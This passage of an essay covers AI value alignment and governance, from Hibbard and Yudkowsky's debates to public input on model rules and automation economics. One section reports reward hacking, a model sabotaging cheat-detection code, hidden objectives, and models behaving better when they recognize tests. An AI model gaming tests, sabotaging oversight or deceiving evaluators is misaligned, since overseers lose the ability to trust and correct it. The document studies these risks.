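Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a picture from a person. But Muehlhauser's distinction between knowing human values and being motivated by them applies here too. Suppose a machine scores plans by the number of smiles they produce. Its model predicts that better schools and hospitals will produce 10 billion smiles and that a factory for tiny faces will produce 10²⁰. It also correctly predicts that the factory would horrify people and that they would say they never meant this. The machine still builds the factory because the score counts only smiles. A better model of the world would make its predictions more accurate but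 would not change how it scores plans.

The same distinction weakens Hibbard's own examples. He also values his wife's health, her company and the truth, so he doesn't drug her, and babies have many needs besides smiles. Evolution gave people all these values together, whereas his machine would have only the one its builders put in.

A machine might ignore people. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* notes that a system whose only goal is reward may hijack its own reward (wireheading). The paper also suggests that such a system might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware.

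### The error of 2001 and its repair

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012), Hibbard conceded that his proposal had a serious fault. The machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He said this made the argument about smiling faces "moot", though he still thought that argument wrong. Yet the fault he admitted is very close to half of what Yudkowsky had said in 2003, since giving people euphoride is one way to make them easier to satisfy.

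Hibbard's solution was for the machine to judge future outcomes by people's present values. Suppose a machine could either improve a woman's life until she rated it 0.8 out of 1, or alter her brain so that she rated sitting in an empty room at 1. A machine that goes by her future ratings would alter her brain. She might now rate the empty room at 0.05, so a machine that goes by her present values would improve her life instead.

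Hibbard proposed two machines to learn people's values. He thought people could not write down their own values accurately, just as linguists could not write rules good enough for translation software. That software improved when programs began to learn from large samples of real speech. The first machine would watch people talk with many separate AIs of about human ability and build a model of the world that included each person's values. It would only report this model. Before acting, the second machine would show each simulated person an interactive view of a possible future and ask for a rating.

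The second machine would also score the state of the world as represented in its model, rather than its camera images. If it scored the images, it could cheat by holding up a photograph of happy people. That would not raise a score based on the model, because the model would include the photograph.

Hibbard offered no proof that the second machine would be safe, and he acknowledged that people would be looking at a future rather than living in it. His 2019 article adds that the design is not practical to compute. He expanded the design in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) and was pleased to find Stuart Russell proposing something similar in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell's machine starts out uncertain of what people prefer and learns it from their behavior. Both approaches are a clear improvement on the 2001 column because neither depends on smiles.

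A little-discussed problem is that a simulation detailed enough to explore a future and judge it might itself be a mind. If so, the machine would be creating and ending billions of minds that the 2008 condition protects.

### What people would want if they knew more

Present values may rest on mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would wish for if people had more knowledge, could think faster and were closer to "the people we wished we were". It would then act where those wishes agree. Hibbard and others called this collective volition.

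The proposal includes several safeguards. The machine measures how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, how far it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now. It needs much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent something. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine is supposed to stop visibly and safely.

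In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) welcomed the theory as an improvement on the Singularity Institute's earlier guidelines but doubted that people's wishes would ever converge, since the future is uncertain and even the laws of physics are unsettled. He objected that the theory specified no values for the machine while it was still learning, and that it seemed to assume a final state of humanity, although history has never had one. He also objected to its ridicule of machines that recognize smiles, since it relied on a machine that recognizes screams.

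His strongest objection was political. If the wishes failed to converge and the careful machine shut itself down, nothing would stop Google or the Defense Department from building another kind. He also repeated his warning that the government would seize a small group's work. He cited its attempt to suppress the work of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, after Davida applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977.

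The objection about a final state is less convincing, because Yudkowsky wanted the machine to leave options open wherever humanity had not yet decided. Hibbard also argued from Gödel's theorem that a machine whose goals were provably stable would be less capable than a human. That claim relies on an argument by the physicist Roger Penrose that most logicians reject.

The two proposals later became more alike. The simulated people in Hibbard's 2012 design explore a future before they rate it, so they know more than the people they represent. A simulated Fred would see that box A was empty. Yudkowsky extrapolates much further, to wishes that Fred might not understand. He warned that people who claim to know what is good for others tend to meddle in their lives, but thought different precautions applied to machines. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the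 approach only to builders who are extremely confident that they can give a machine complicated goals, and the evidence so far does not justify that confidence.

### Whether an inspector could check

A law requiring machines to hold a value can be enforced only if someone can check whether they hold it. In Hibbard's 2012 design, the value is a formula in a separate part of the program, so an inspector could at least read it. Today's language models have no such part, and whatever values they get from training are spread over billions of numbers that people can only partly interpret.

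The resulting values may differ from the ones the builders meant to reward. In June 2025 METR described models that cheated on its programming tests, a practice called reward hacking. For example, a model might tamper with the timer instead of making a program faster. The models cheated even though they could recognize, when METR asked, that users would not want this.

Learning to cheat can also lead a model to misbehave in ways nobody rewarded. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that this happened to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect such cheating. Further training made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but some of the misbehavior persisted when it worked on longer tasks by itself. Because the researchers had told the model about the cheats beforehand, the experiment shows that this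 can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting partly remedied the problem.

An inspector's chances of success depend heavily on access to the model. In March 2025 another group led by Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. A real inspection would be harder, because these teams were looking for one planted objective in a model whose makers knew the answer.

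Behavioral tests can put an upper limit on a model's failure rate, but the limit is not very reassuring. If a model passes all of N independent tests, an inspector can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/N of the time. After 10,000 tests the limit is about 0.03%, so a model that handles 100 million conversations a day could still fail in 30,000 of them.

Even that calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) warned that motives which produce harmless behavior at one stage may become catastrophic as a machine gains knowledge and power. A reader's comment under *Magical Categories* adds that a machine which wanted to manufacture smiles would have good reason to deceive its programmers while it was weak. Recent tests face a version of this problem. OpenAI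 and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that training had reduced one model's covert rule-breaking from 13% of tests to 0.4%. The trained model was also more likely to remark that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognized the tests.

For now, an inspector could confirm that a builder had followed a sound procedure and that tests had found no serious failure, but not that a model values everyone's satisfaction. The failure Yudkowsky described would not appear in any test until the model was strong enough to act on it.

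### Enhanced and uploaded people

The requirement to value everyone applies to people as well as machines. Hibbard expected some people to enlarge their brains and others to upload their minds into machines. He feared what selfish people would do with such minds, but thought society would not accept a ban on either uploading or intelligent machines.

In the 2005 draft, Hibbard therefore proposed letting people upload into superior brains only if they accepted new values that favored everyone's long-term happiness. At first an uploaded woman would behave as she always had, and so would be "the same person". Under the new values, she would then gradually learn to give up selfishness and the fear of outsiders. She would have to relearn much of her behavior anyway to use additional eyes and hands. Hibbard described the method more bluntly in the 2001 column, where he expected "constant and irresistible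 negative reinforcement" to remove the old emotions.

It is doubtful that she would still be the same person after some years. If she valued everyone alike, with extra weight for the unhappiest, her own children would matter to her no more than any other equally happy people. Hibbard modeled the machine on a mother's love for her children, but a real mother who accepted the bargain could lose that particular love. The 2008 wording may be kinder, because it requires her to value everyone but doesn't forbid her to value some people more.

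The liberty objection is that no government should have the power to change what a person wants. Laws ordinarily restrict conduct. A pilot must follow the rules of the air but may resent them, and a society that altered the minds of resentful pilots would be far more oppressive than one that revoked their licenses. A government that could make people more loving could also make them more obedient.

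Hibbard could answer that nobody has to accept the requirement. A person who keeps normal human intelligence keeps her motives, and those who want power over others have always had to accept conditions. This answer is good as long as people can realistically refuse, but it would be much weaker if uploading were the only way to avoid death or if ordinary people could no longer earn a living. The 2008 condition helps a little because it applies only to greater intelligence, so a government could allow people to live indefinitely with ordinary minds and their own motives.

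Consent is also a difficulty, because the woman would presumably say after the change that she was glad of it, which would prove very little when the procedure was designed to make her glad. Treating her gladness as proof would repeat the error Hibbard found in his own 2001 column, with a surgeon in place of the machine. Under the rule he adopted in 2012, only her values before the change should count, and she would need to understand beforehand what she would stop caring about. In 2019 Hibbard "wholeheartedly" agreed with Russell that people should resist the temptation to engineer human preferences with AI. He did not say whether this ruled out his earlier bargain, but he called it an interesting question how people today would value futures in which their values had changed.

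## Shared control of the technology

Hibbard wants the public to decide which values a powerful mind must hold, but "shared control" can mean four quite different things:

- Elected governments make rules for the people who build the machines.
- A government, or several governments together, owns the machines.
- Outsiders can learn what the machines are for and how they work, or even copy them.
- The builders ask members of the public what values a machine should have.

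A society could have any one of these without the others. For example, a government could own a machine and keep it secret, or a company could publish every detail of a model without asking anyone how it should behave.

### Rules made through elected government

In the 2003 critique, Hibbard wrote that the public usually defends itself against powerful people through broad political movements and elected governments, and that this would matter more than ever in the singularity. Voters would control the machines only indirectly. They would elect legislators, who would set up an agency to inspect the companies that train the machines, and at each step people would have to judge the work of others who know more than they do.

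Governments have some practice at overseeing experts who know more than legislators do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) treats central banks as the best-developed example. Central bankers understand monetary policy better than legislators, but they publish minutes, answer questions in the legislature, and can lose their posts when politicians make new appointments. These checks work separately, so a bank that explains its decisions badly still has to answer to the legislature. Anyone can also compare inflation with the bank's target. AI safety has no comparable figure, so voters probably wouldn't notice a year of near misses, though they would notice a disaster.

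National elections also leave out most of the people the models affect. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and Americans and European Union citizens together are about a tenth. Everyone else has to live with the same models without a vote on the American or European rules.

In 2008 Hibbard thought many politicians already knew about the coming singularity but kept quiet for fear of alienating voters. They have less reason to keep quiet now. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a February poll in which American voters chose between pairs of opposing statements and strongly preferred human control of AI and legal liability for companies. But this was a campaign's own poll, and legislators can learn little from such choices about which rule to write.

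### A laboratory owned in common

Owning a machine gives more control than regulating it, because an owner can decide what the machine is for and regulation mostly sets prohibitions. A public wealth fund that held shares and paid dividends would share the income without necessarily giving the public a say in decisions. Under the strict version of Hibbard's draft regulation, a national government would own the most powerful machines. An international laboratory would extend control beyond one country. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium of states that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

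The usual model for such a project is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its members, about 25 mostly European states, pay according to national income, but each has one vote in the governing council. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has about 4% of the votes. The council decides most questions by simple majority, but appointing the director-general takes two thirds of all members. The founding convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Scientists from other countries can work there, although the council can end a country's cooperation, as it did with Russia in 2024.

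An AI laboratory could copy much of this. Members would contribute chips as well as money, and their researchers would share time on the finished machine. But the laboratory could not safely copy the rule about publication, because a stolen model is far more useful to an attacker than a measurement of a particle. Members would have to send their questions to the laboratory instead of taking copies of the model.

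The voting rule would be harder to agree on. If the laboratory had 20 members with one vote each, 11 of them could overrule the United States and China, which would probably supply most of the chips. If votes followed contributions, a state that paid 55% could decide every ordinary vote alone. The International Monetary Fund weights votes by financial shares and requires 85% of the vote for its most important decisions, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block them by itself. A similar veto in the laboratory could prevent a dangerous training run, but it could also prevent members from stopping one. The laboratory could address this by requiring approval from 15 of its 20 members to start a training run and letting any six halt one.

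Even a good voting rule would not stop soldiers from seizing a laboratory. The main objection to having a single laboratory is that the host government, disloyal staff or a thief would need to seize only one place. Suppose each laboratory has a 2% chance per year of being captured in one of these ways, independently of the others. Over 20 years, the chance is 33% for one laboratory. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one is captured is 87%, but the chance that all five are is only 0.4%. Five laboratories are safer if the other four could restrain whoever captured the fifth, but one is safer if a single stolen copy would be enough to dominate everyone.

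The members could encrypt the model and divide the key so that 15 of them would have to cooperate to unlock it. This would protect a stored copy, but a model has to be unlocked to run, and whoever controls the building while it is running may also control the model. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, to keep options open. An expiry date would help if members grew used to their power, but it would not stop a host country that had already used its army to seize the building.

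### Hibbard's case for openness

Hibbard has increasingly favored openness as a form of shared control, a view he reached through an argument about monopoly. In *Should Standard Oil Own the Roads?* (2003), he imagined that if the US government had never prosecuted Standard Oil, the company could have taken over the car industry by refusing to sell gasoline to anyone who drove another company's car. He thought the dominant maker of operating systems could do something similar with new hardware meant to prevent illegal copying. Hardware that stopped all copying would have to control everything people said and heard online, and the same controls could shut out competitors and free software.

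Hibbard ends the column by asking whose interests intelligent machines will serve, but he doesn't yet call for open AI. Three months later, he suggested building a similar control into powerful chips to enforce his draft regulation, so he evidently objected less to the device than to who would control it.

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard argued that designs for superhuman AI should be open source, so that anyone could read them. People rely on experts to act for them, as citizens rely on officials and shareholders rely on executives, but these experts may serve themselves unless the people they represent can see what they are doing. The builders of superhuman AI will make decisions for all of humanity "whether they like it or not", so Hibbard also wanted law and public opinion to treat them as humanity's agents.

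Hibbard also had a technical reason for openness. The AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Hibbard inferred that nobody can prove an AI will stay friendly either, because an intention has to be carried out in the physical world. He thought the next best thing was to have as many intelligent people as possible search the design for flaws. He also offered evidence, which he admitted was anecdotal, that openness improves people's behavior. The users of Vis5D, a visualization system he released in 1989, surprised him with their generosity, while the users of a proprietary system in his department mistrusted one another.

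The argument that many readers will find flaws has a mixed record even for ordinary software. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a security program that much of the internet used, sat in public code for about two years before anyone reported it. The argument fits language models less well because, although the code that trains a model is fairly short and readable, the model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that people can't read the way they read code. But access to a model's internal workings and training data helps people find problems, as the experiment with a hidden objective showed.

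By 2016 Hibbard was asking for openness about AI's purpose as well as its design. In *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues (2016) called for "transparency about what AI is used for and how it works" and asked readers to sign an online petition. They argued that people could resist a chatbot's hidden persuasion if they knew about it, and that the public could step in if builders were taking risks for fear of falling behind. They also expected people in poor countries to adapt open technology to local needs without waiting for a corporation to find it profitable.

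Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of Volkswagen, which trade secrecy had allowed to claim that its emissions software did one thing when it did another. Outsiders can sometimes detect such false claims without seeing the code. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from cars on the road.

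His worry then moved from the design of machines to the people who run them. In *We Need AI Transparency* (2019), an op-ed that the *New York Times* did not print, he warned that whoever controls the servers behind billions of microphones and cameras will eventually have absolute power. Hibbard (2020), in *Preserving Human Freedom in the Information Age*, proposed five policies for all equipment that processes information, from phones to AI servers:

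- People may say anything to the equipment, including in encrypted form, though they may be liable for some of it afterwards.
- They may limit who receives what they say.
- Everyone whom a message affects may know who sent it, and if a company sent it, who runs and owns the company.
- Everyone may read the source code and design documents of equipment that affects them or holds information about them.
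- Human courts, and never the equipment, decide who is liable.

The third policy abolishes anonymous speech, which would expose dissidents and whistleblowers along with swindlers. Hibbard opens the proposal by quoting Benjamin Franklin on free speech, but Franklin published that line in 1722 under a pseudonym, Silence Dogood. The policies also allow exceptions for military equipment that exchanges information only with uniformed personnel. This is a large exception, given that Hibbard expects governments to build machines that value military power.

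Hibbard's website lists a June 2025 article in which Amodei argued for transparency. Hibbard had reason to welcome it, but Amodei wanted companies to publish their safety policies and tests, which would reveal much less than their source code.

### Open models and malicious users

Openness about AI can include releasing its code, which Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objected to in her reply to Hibbard's message *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016). She thought it very important for people to know what AI is used for and how it works, but dangerous to release the code of advanced systems, especially faulty code that could do harm in the hands of laypeople.

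Hibbard answered by repeating his earlier arguments that well-funded democratic governments would develop the technology first and that secret projects would be hard to hide. In 2008 he also rejected the comparison with nuclear secrets. He argued that the elites who control nuclear weapons have good reasons not to use them, because a war would destroy wealth and undermine their legitimacy, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would only become more powerful. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) argues that algorithms alone would not help "bad guys" much, because their systems would still need data about the world, and collecting it would expose them.

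These answers apply to someone who has a design and must still build the machine. They work badly for open-weight models, which companies release as files that already contain what the model learned from its data and that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took about 2.1 million chip-hours to train on H100s, or some 240 years on a single chip, but it can run on just one. Inspectors could hardly miss training on that scale, but they have almost no chance of noticing someone running the finished model.

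How much harm this allows depends on what the model can do. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible by training it further on biology and hacking. It reported that the further-trained model was still less capable in these fields than its closed model o3, and added little to what other open models could do. This is reassuring about gpt-oss, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and its tests did not cover later, stronger models.

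In August 2025 another group, from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that filtering texts on dangerous biology out of a model's training data made the model resist 10,000 steps of further training intended to teach it that material. But the model could still use such information if it appeared in a prompt. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 warned that developers can't recall an open-weight model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily than a closed model's, and that they can run it unmonitored.

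Closed models don't keep criminals out either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations. But unlike the developer of an open model that people run on their own computers, Anthropic could see what the hackers were doing and close their accounts.

Hibbard's strongest reply is to ask how anyone could know that "Dr. Good", the supposedly responsible builder, really is good. He also expected intelligence to earn money that buys more intelligence, until a few large AIs shaped the world. These concerns are a good reason to make builders disclose what their systems are for and let independent researchers examine them, but a weaker reason to publish the weights of the most capable models, because publication can't be reversed. Hibbard rejects the compromise of third-party audits because he thinks secret information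 is so valuable that it will corrupt the auditor. The "soft pressure" that auditors described in California gives this argument some support.

Open weights give each person control over their own copy and no say over anyone else's. This protects people from a company that might withdraw or distort the product, but it doesn't let a community decide together what the technology should do.

### Asking the public directly

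Two companies have asked the public what values a model should have. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to choose between answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let Americans write a constitution. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

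| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 | About 1,000 |
| How chosen | US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had some familiarity with generative AI | Residents of 19 countries who could read English, about a third of them in the US |
| What they did | Proposed rules and voted on them | Ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts |
| What changed | A separate experimental model | Some wording and rules in the Model Spec |
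| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic's participants cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers had removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they thought irrelevant, 275 statements remained. Statistical software divided the voters into two opinion groups, A with 708 members and B with 386. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants whom Huang and colleagues report.) Each statement then received a score:

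score = (share of A that agrees) × (share of B that agrees)

Statements that scored at least about 0.72 went into the constitution. If 95% of group A and 40% of group B liked a rule, 76% of all voters would support it, but it would fail because multiplying the two groups' rates gives a score of only 0.38. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of rule by the majority, which is a little unfair because a rule with majority support can still fail. But the formula protects a minority only if it is large enough to form its own group. A rule that harmed 5% of the people in each group could win everyone else's votes and pass with a score of 0.90.

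The researchers made many other choices. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles. They dropped the proposal that an AI should report illegal activity because the model could not do so. They set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) counts 75 principles in the public version and 58 in Anthropic's.

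The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. They did equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer. The public's model declined to answer political questions more often, so its answers matched the opinions of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less well.

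Anthropic had no obligation to act on any of this. It continued to use its own constitution for Claude, and said in 2024 that it had added one principle from the experiment, about disability rights.

OpenAI's participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that OpenAI had instructed to rank answers by its Model Spec. That model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably explains some of the agreement. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which went to internal review without a further check by the participants. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences, refused to allow political content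 tailored to particular people, and postponed a decision on erotica.

The refusal may well have been wise, given how persuasive chatbots are, but it also shows that OpenAI had the final say. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that such exercises "help keep humanity in control" of AI, but a company that can reject any proposal is only consulting people. The public also has the least influence over the most important rules, because OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a change the higher it comes in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions.

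A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate a population's opinion to within about 3 percentage points, however large the population. OpenAI's sample was not random, though. If its participants outside the United States were spread evenly over the other 18 countries, there would be about 37 from each, and even a random sample of 37 could be off by 16 points. A larger and better sample would fix that problem, but participants would share control only if the company promised in advance to follow the result, or had to justify each refusal to someone who could overrule it.

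### Whether voters are competent to decide

A binding vote would be a mistake if the voters didn't understand what they were deciding. On May 29, 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that democracy confers "faith and the illusion of infallibility". He thought Congress couldn't understand how little it knew, and that people with "the holy indignation of the voters" behind them would lack the humility to survive a singularity. Samantha Atkins, who had joined the quarrel between Hibbard and Yudkowsky a week earlier, wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra.

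Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. On the web page of his critique, he later compared the institute's supporters to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. He thought movements that claim to serve humanity but despise ordinary people always cause misery when they get power.

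Hibbard and Yudkowsky were answering different questions. Hibbard's reply is about what happens when nobody can remove the people in power, but it does not show that voters would recognize a safe design. Nor does Yudkowsky's criticism, which is about technical judgment, show that a small group would know its own limits any better.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority voting magnifies whatever slight tendency voters have toward being right or wrong. Suppose that 10,001 people vote independently on a question with a right answer. If each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The voters look equally decisive in both cases. If they all got their opinion from the same chatbot, the majority would be no more likely to be right than a single voter.

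Many questions about superintelligence have no right answer for an expert to find. Jones's calculations showed that people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much risk to accept for more wealth. Voters are the best judges of that tradeoff, and they could set the acceptable risk while engineers work out whether a design meets it. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the belief that superior knowledge alone gives someone the right to rule. Rost also cites Jason Brennan, who argues that voters' incompetence justifies restricting political participation, and Hélène Landemore, who argues that a varied group can do better than individual experts by deliberating.

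Yudkowsky made a better argument earlier that month. He wrote that neither women nor Black people could vote in the United States at the start of the twentieth century, which was roughly true, and that the future would almost certainly regard the people of 2003 as barbarians. He argued that it would be no fairer for one civilization to fix the values of the next billion years than for one individual to do it. This is an argument against any permanent decision, including one that everybody voted for. It is a much weaker argument against democracy, which regularly lets people reverse earlier decisions.

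### Handing enforcement to a machine

People could lose that ability to reverse a decision if a machine enforced it. In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019) warns that new technologies give small groups the power to do enormous harm. Some scholars want states to respond with mass surveillance of their citizens. Torres objects that the same technologies weaken states, so even a less liberal government might fail to enforce its laws. Torres sees only one plausible escape, a "supersingleton", which is a single authority at the top of the world order, run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a "post-singularity social contract". Torres considers this another reason to prioritize the problem of controlling such a machine. Hibbard's draft regulation was similar in that he expected safe machines to take over enforcement after the singularity.

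This is close to Hobbes's contract, with a machine as the sovereign. In *Leviathan*, people agree with one another to obey a ruler who is not a party to the agreement, and they have no right to take the power back. A human ruler needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order, but a superintelligence might not need them.

People could write the terms of Torres's contract together and still have no control once it took effect. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone who *can* interfere arbitrarily, whether or not they do. By that standard, as Rost points out, a perfectly kind superintelligence dominates people unless they can effectively challenge it. Someone who cares mainly about staying alive may accept this, and Torres's argument is strongest for such a person, but it would still not be shared control.

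Rost examines a milder arrangement, in which a superintelligence has authority only over a defined field, such as checking that states keep a treaty. Humans can suspend or dissolve its role and must periodically renew it. Rost finds structural failures on four of the paper's six tests, even when the machine tries to do its job, and thinks better institutions could probably repair only two of them. The hardest problems are that people might be unable to follow the machine's reasons even with full access to them, and that its advantage over people would be permanent. People could instead judge the machine by its results, as patients judge a surgeon, but if it understood the measures better than they did, it could influence the results they saw.

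The outcome then depends on whether the machine would give up power when told to. Rost compares it to a Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. But he was only somewhat more capable than his fellow citizens, who expected him to step down, and he would have suffered if he had refused. A superintelligence might have no such reasons to resign, so people would have to rely on its design. Rost considers only a single machine and leaves open whether several with different aims could check one another.

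People would keep more control if they let a machine detect threats but kept the use of force for themselves. A machine could report that a building contained an illegal laboratory, and human inspectors could go and look. A judge could then decide what to do without understanding how the machine found it. This would work for a data center that takes months to build, but not for an engineered disease that could spread around the world before a court met, which is the kind of threat Torres has in mind. The machine would have to act against the disease first, and the public could only argue afterwards about whether the action was right.

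## Income and political power without human labour

Even if people had a say in what the machines did, they would still need an income, and most adults now live on wages, their own or a relative's. The blog post *disbelieve accept resist steer simplify or enhance* (2024) uses the futurist Calum Chace's term "economic singularity" for the change after which most people can't earn enough from paid work. Replacing the lost wages is mostly a matter of taxes. But work also gives people power that a tax can't replace, because a government or company that depends on their work has to keep them willing to do it.

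### A forecast for 2080

In the 2008 article, Hibbard used Social Security, the US public pension system, to bring the subject into current politics. The system's trustees forecast the economy 75 years ahead. In 2006 they expected growth in output per hour to slow to 1.7% a year by 2013 and then stay there until 2080. Hibbard pointed out that it had averaged 2.9% over the previous ten years. Over 75 years the difference is large:

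1.017⁷⁵ ≈ 3.5 and 1.029⁷⁵ ≈ 8.5

An hour's work would produce three and a half times as much by the end of the period at the lower rate of productivity growth, and eight and a half times as much at the higher rate. At the lower rate, the pension fund would run out in 2042. One suggested remedy was raising the retirement age, which Hibbard thought conflicted with his expectation that machines would take every job during the century.

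His two growth rates measure different things. The 2.9% is for businesses outside farming, and the 1.7% is for the whole economy. The U.S. government's 2007 budget also gives 2.9% for businesses outside farming. For the whole economy, the Social Security Trustees' *2006 OASDI Trustees Report* (2006) gives average growth of 2.2% from 1994 to 2004. At that rate output per hour would multiply by 5.1, so a fair comparison is between 3.5 and 5.1. The trustees were still cautious, since two other government offices assumed 2.1%, according to CEPR (2006), a think tank. The 2042 date is for the retirement fund alone. Sidor (2007), in *Social Security*, gives 2040 for the retirement and disability funds combined.

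Output per hour has since grown more slowly than even the trustees expected. According to the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), growth averaged 1.20% a year from 2007 to 2019 and about 1.80% from 2019 to 2025. Output per hour rose by about 28% over those 18 years, compared with the 35% it would have risen at the trustees' old rate and 67% at Hibbard's 2.9%. The trustees now assume growth of 1.63% a year from 2032 onward. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) projects that the retirement fund will run out in 2032 and the combined funds in 2034, after which taxes would cover about 83% of benefits.

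Hibbard wrote that higher productivity growth would delay the date, possibly forever. That holds only if wages rise along with output, because a tax on wages supplies 91.3% of the pension system's revenue. If machines doubled output from 100 units to 200 while workers' share fell from 58% to 20%, wages would fall from 58 units to 40, and the system would lose about 31% of its tax base. Future pensions would shrink too, because they depend on past earnings, but the government would still owe full pensions to people who had already retired.

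The Social Security Trustees assume almost the opposite. They expect labour's share of the economy to rise from an estimated 58.0% in 2025 to 61.2% by 2035 and then stay roughly constant. After adjusting for age, they also expect a slightly larger proportion of adults to be in the labour force in 2100 than in 2024. If Hibbard is right about jobs, these assumptions matter much more than the growth rate he criticized.

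### Retirement at birth

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed lowering the retirement age as machines took over. As he explained to Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, governments would tax companies to subsidize pensions, then retire workers shut out of the job market by automation, one age group after another, until people retired at birth. In a passage that Elon University reproduces, he calls the result "lifetime social-security payments" for everyone. The Futurist (1999) reports that he thought this long retirement could start as early as 2050. He also suggested that people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

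The cost of paying every American an income can be estimated from Social Security, which pays about 71 million people roughly $24,000 a year each. This takes 5.3% of American output, according to the Social Security Trustees. Paying the same amount to all 340 million or so Americans would take about 25%. If output doubled and the payment stayed the same, it would take less than 13%. If 80% of that output went to the owners of capital, a 16% tax on their income would cover the cost.

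A common objection to such payments is that people would stop working. Hibbard accepted a version of this in the 2005 draft, where he attributed communist societies' failure to produce enough wealth to a missing link between people's efforts and their results. The objection weakens as machines take over the work, because total output depends less on human effort. It would matter most during the transition, when a generous pension might lead nurses and electricians to quit before machines could replace them.

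Hibbard also opposed a then-current plan to replace shared pensions with private accounts. Such accounts keep each person's contributions separate, whereas he wanted to share wealth on an international scale. He was right that someone who never finds a job would have nothing to contribute. But an account that holds shares still pays its owner when profits replace wages, while a pension funded by a payroll tax does not. A government could avoid both problems by putting shares into every child's account at birth.

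### Work and wages so far

American employment figures don't yet look like the start of the retirement Moravec described. The trustees put unemployment at 4.3% in 2025 and expect it to settle at 4.5%. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said AI might raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In March 2026 two economists at his company, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI.

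Labour's share of the economy is more worrying. It averaged 62.1% from 1969 to 2019 and 60.4% from 2007 to 2019, then fell to an estimated 58.0% in 2025. If machines were replacing workers, national accounts would show a fall like this. But the decline began long before companies had useful chatbots, and a few years of unusually high profits would also lower labour's share.

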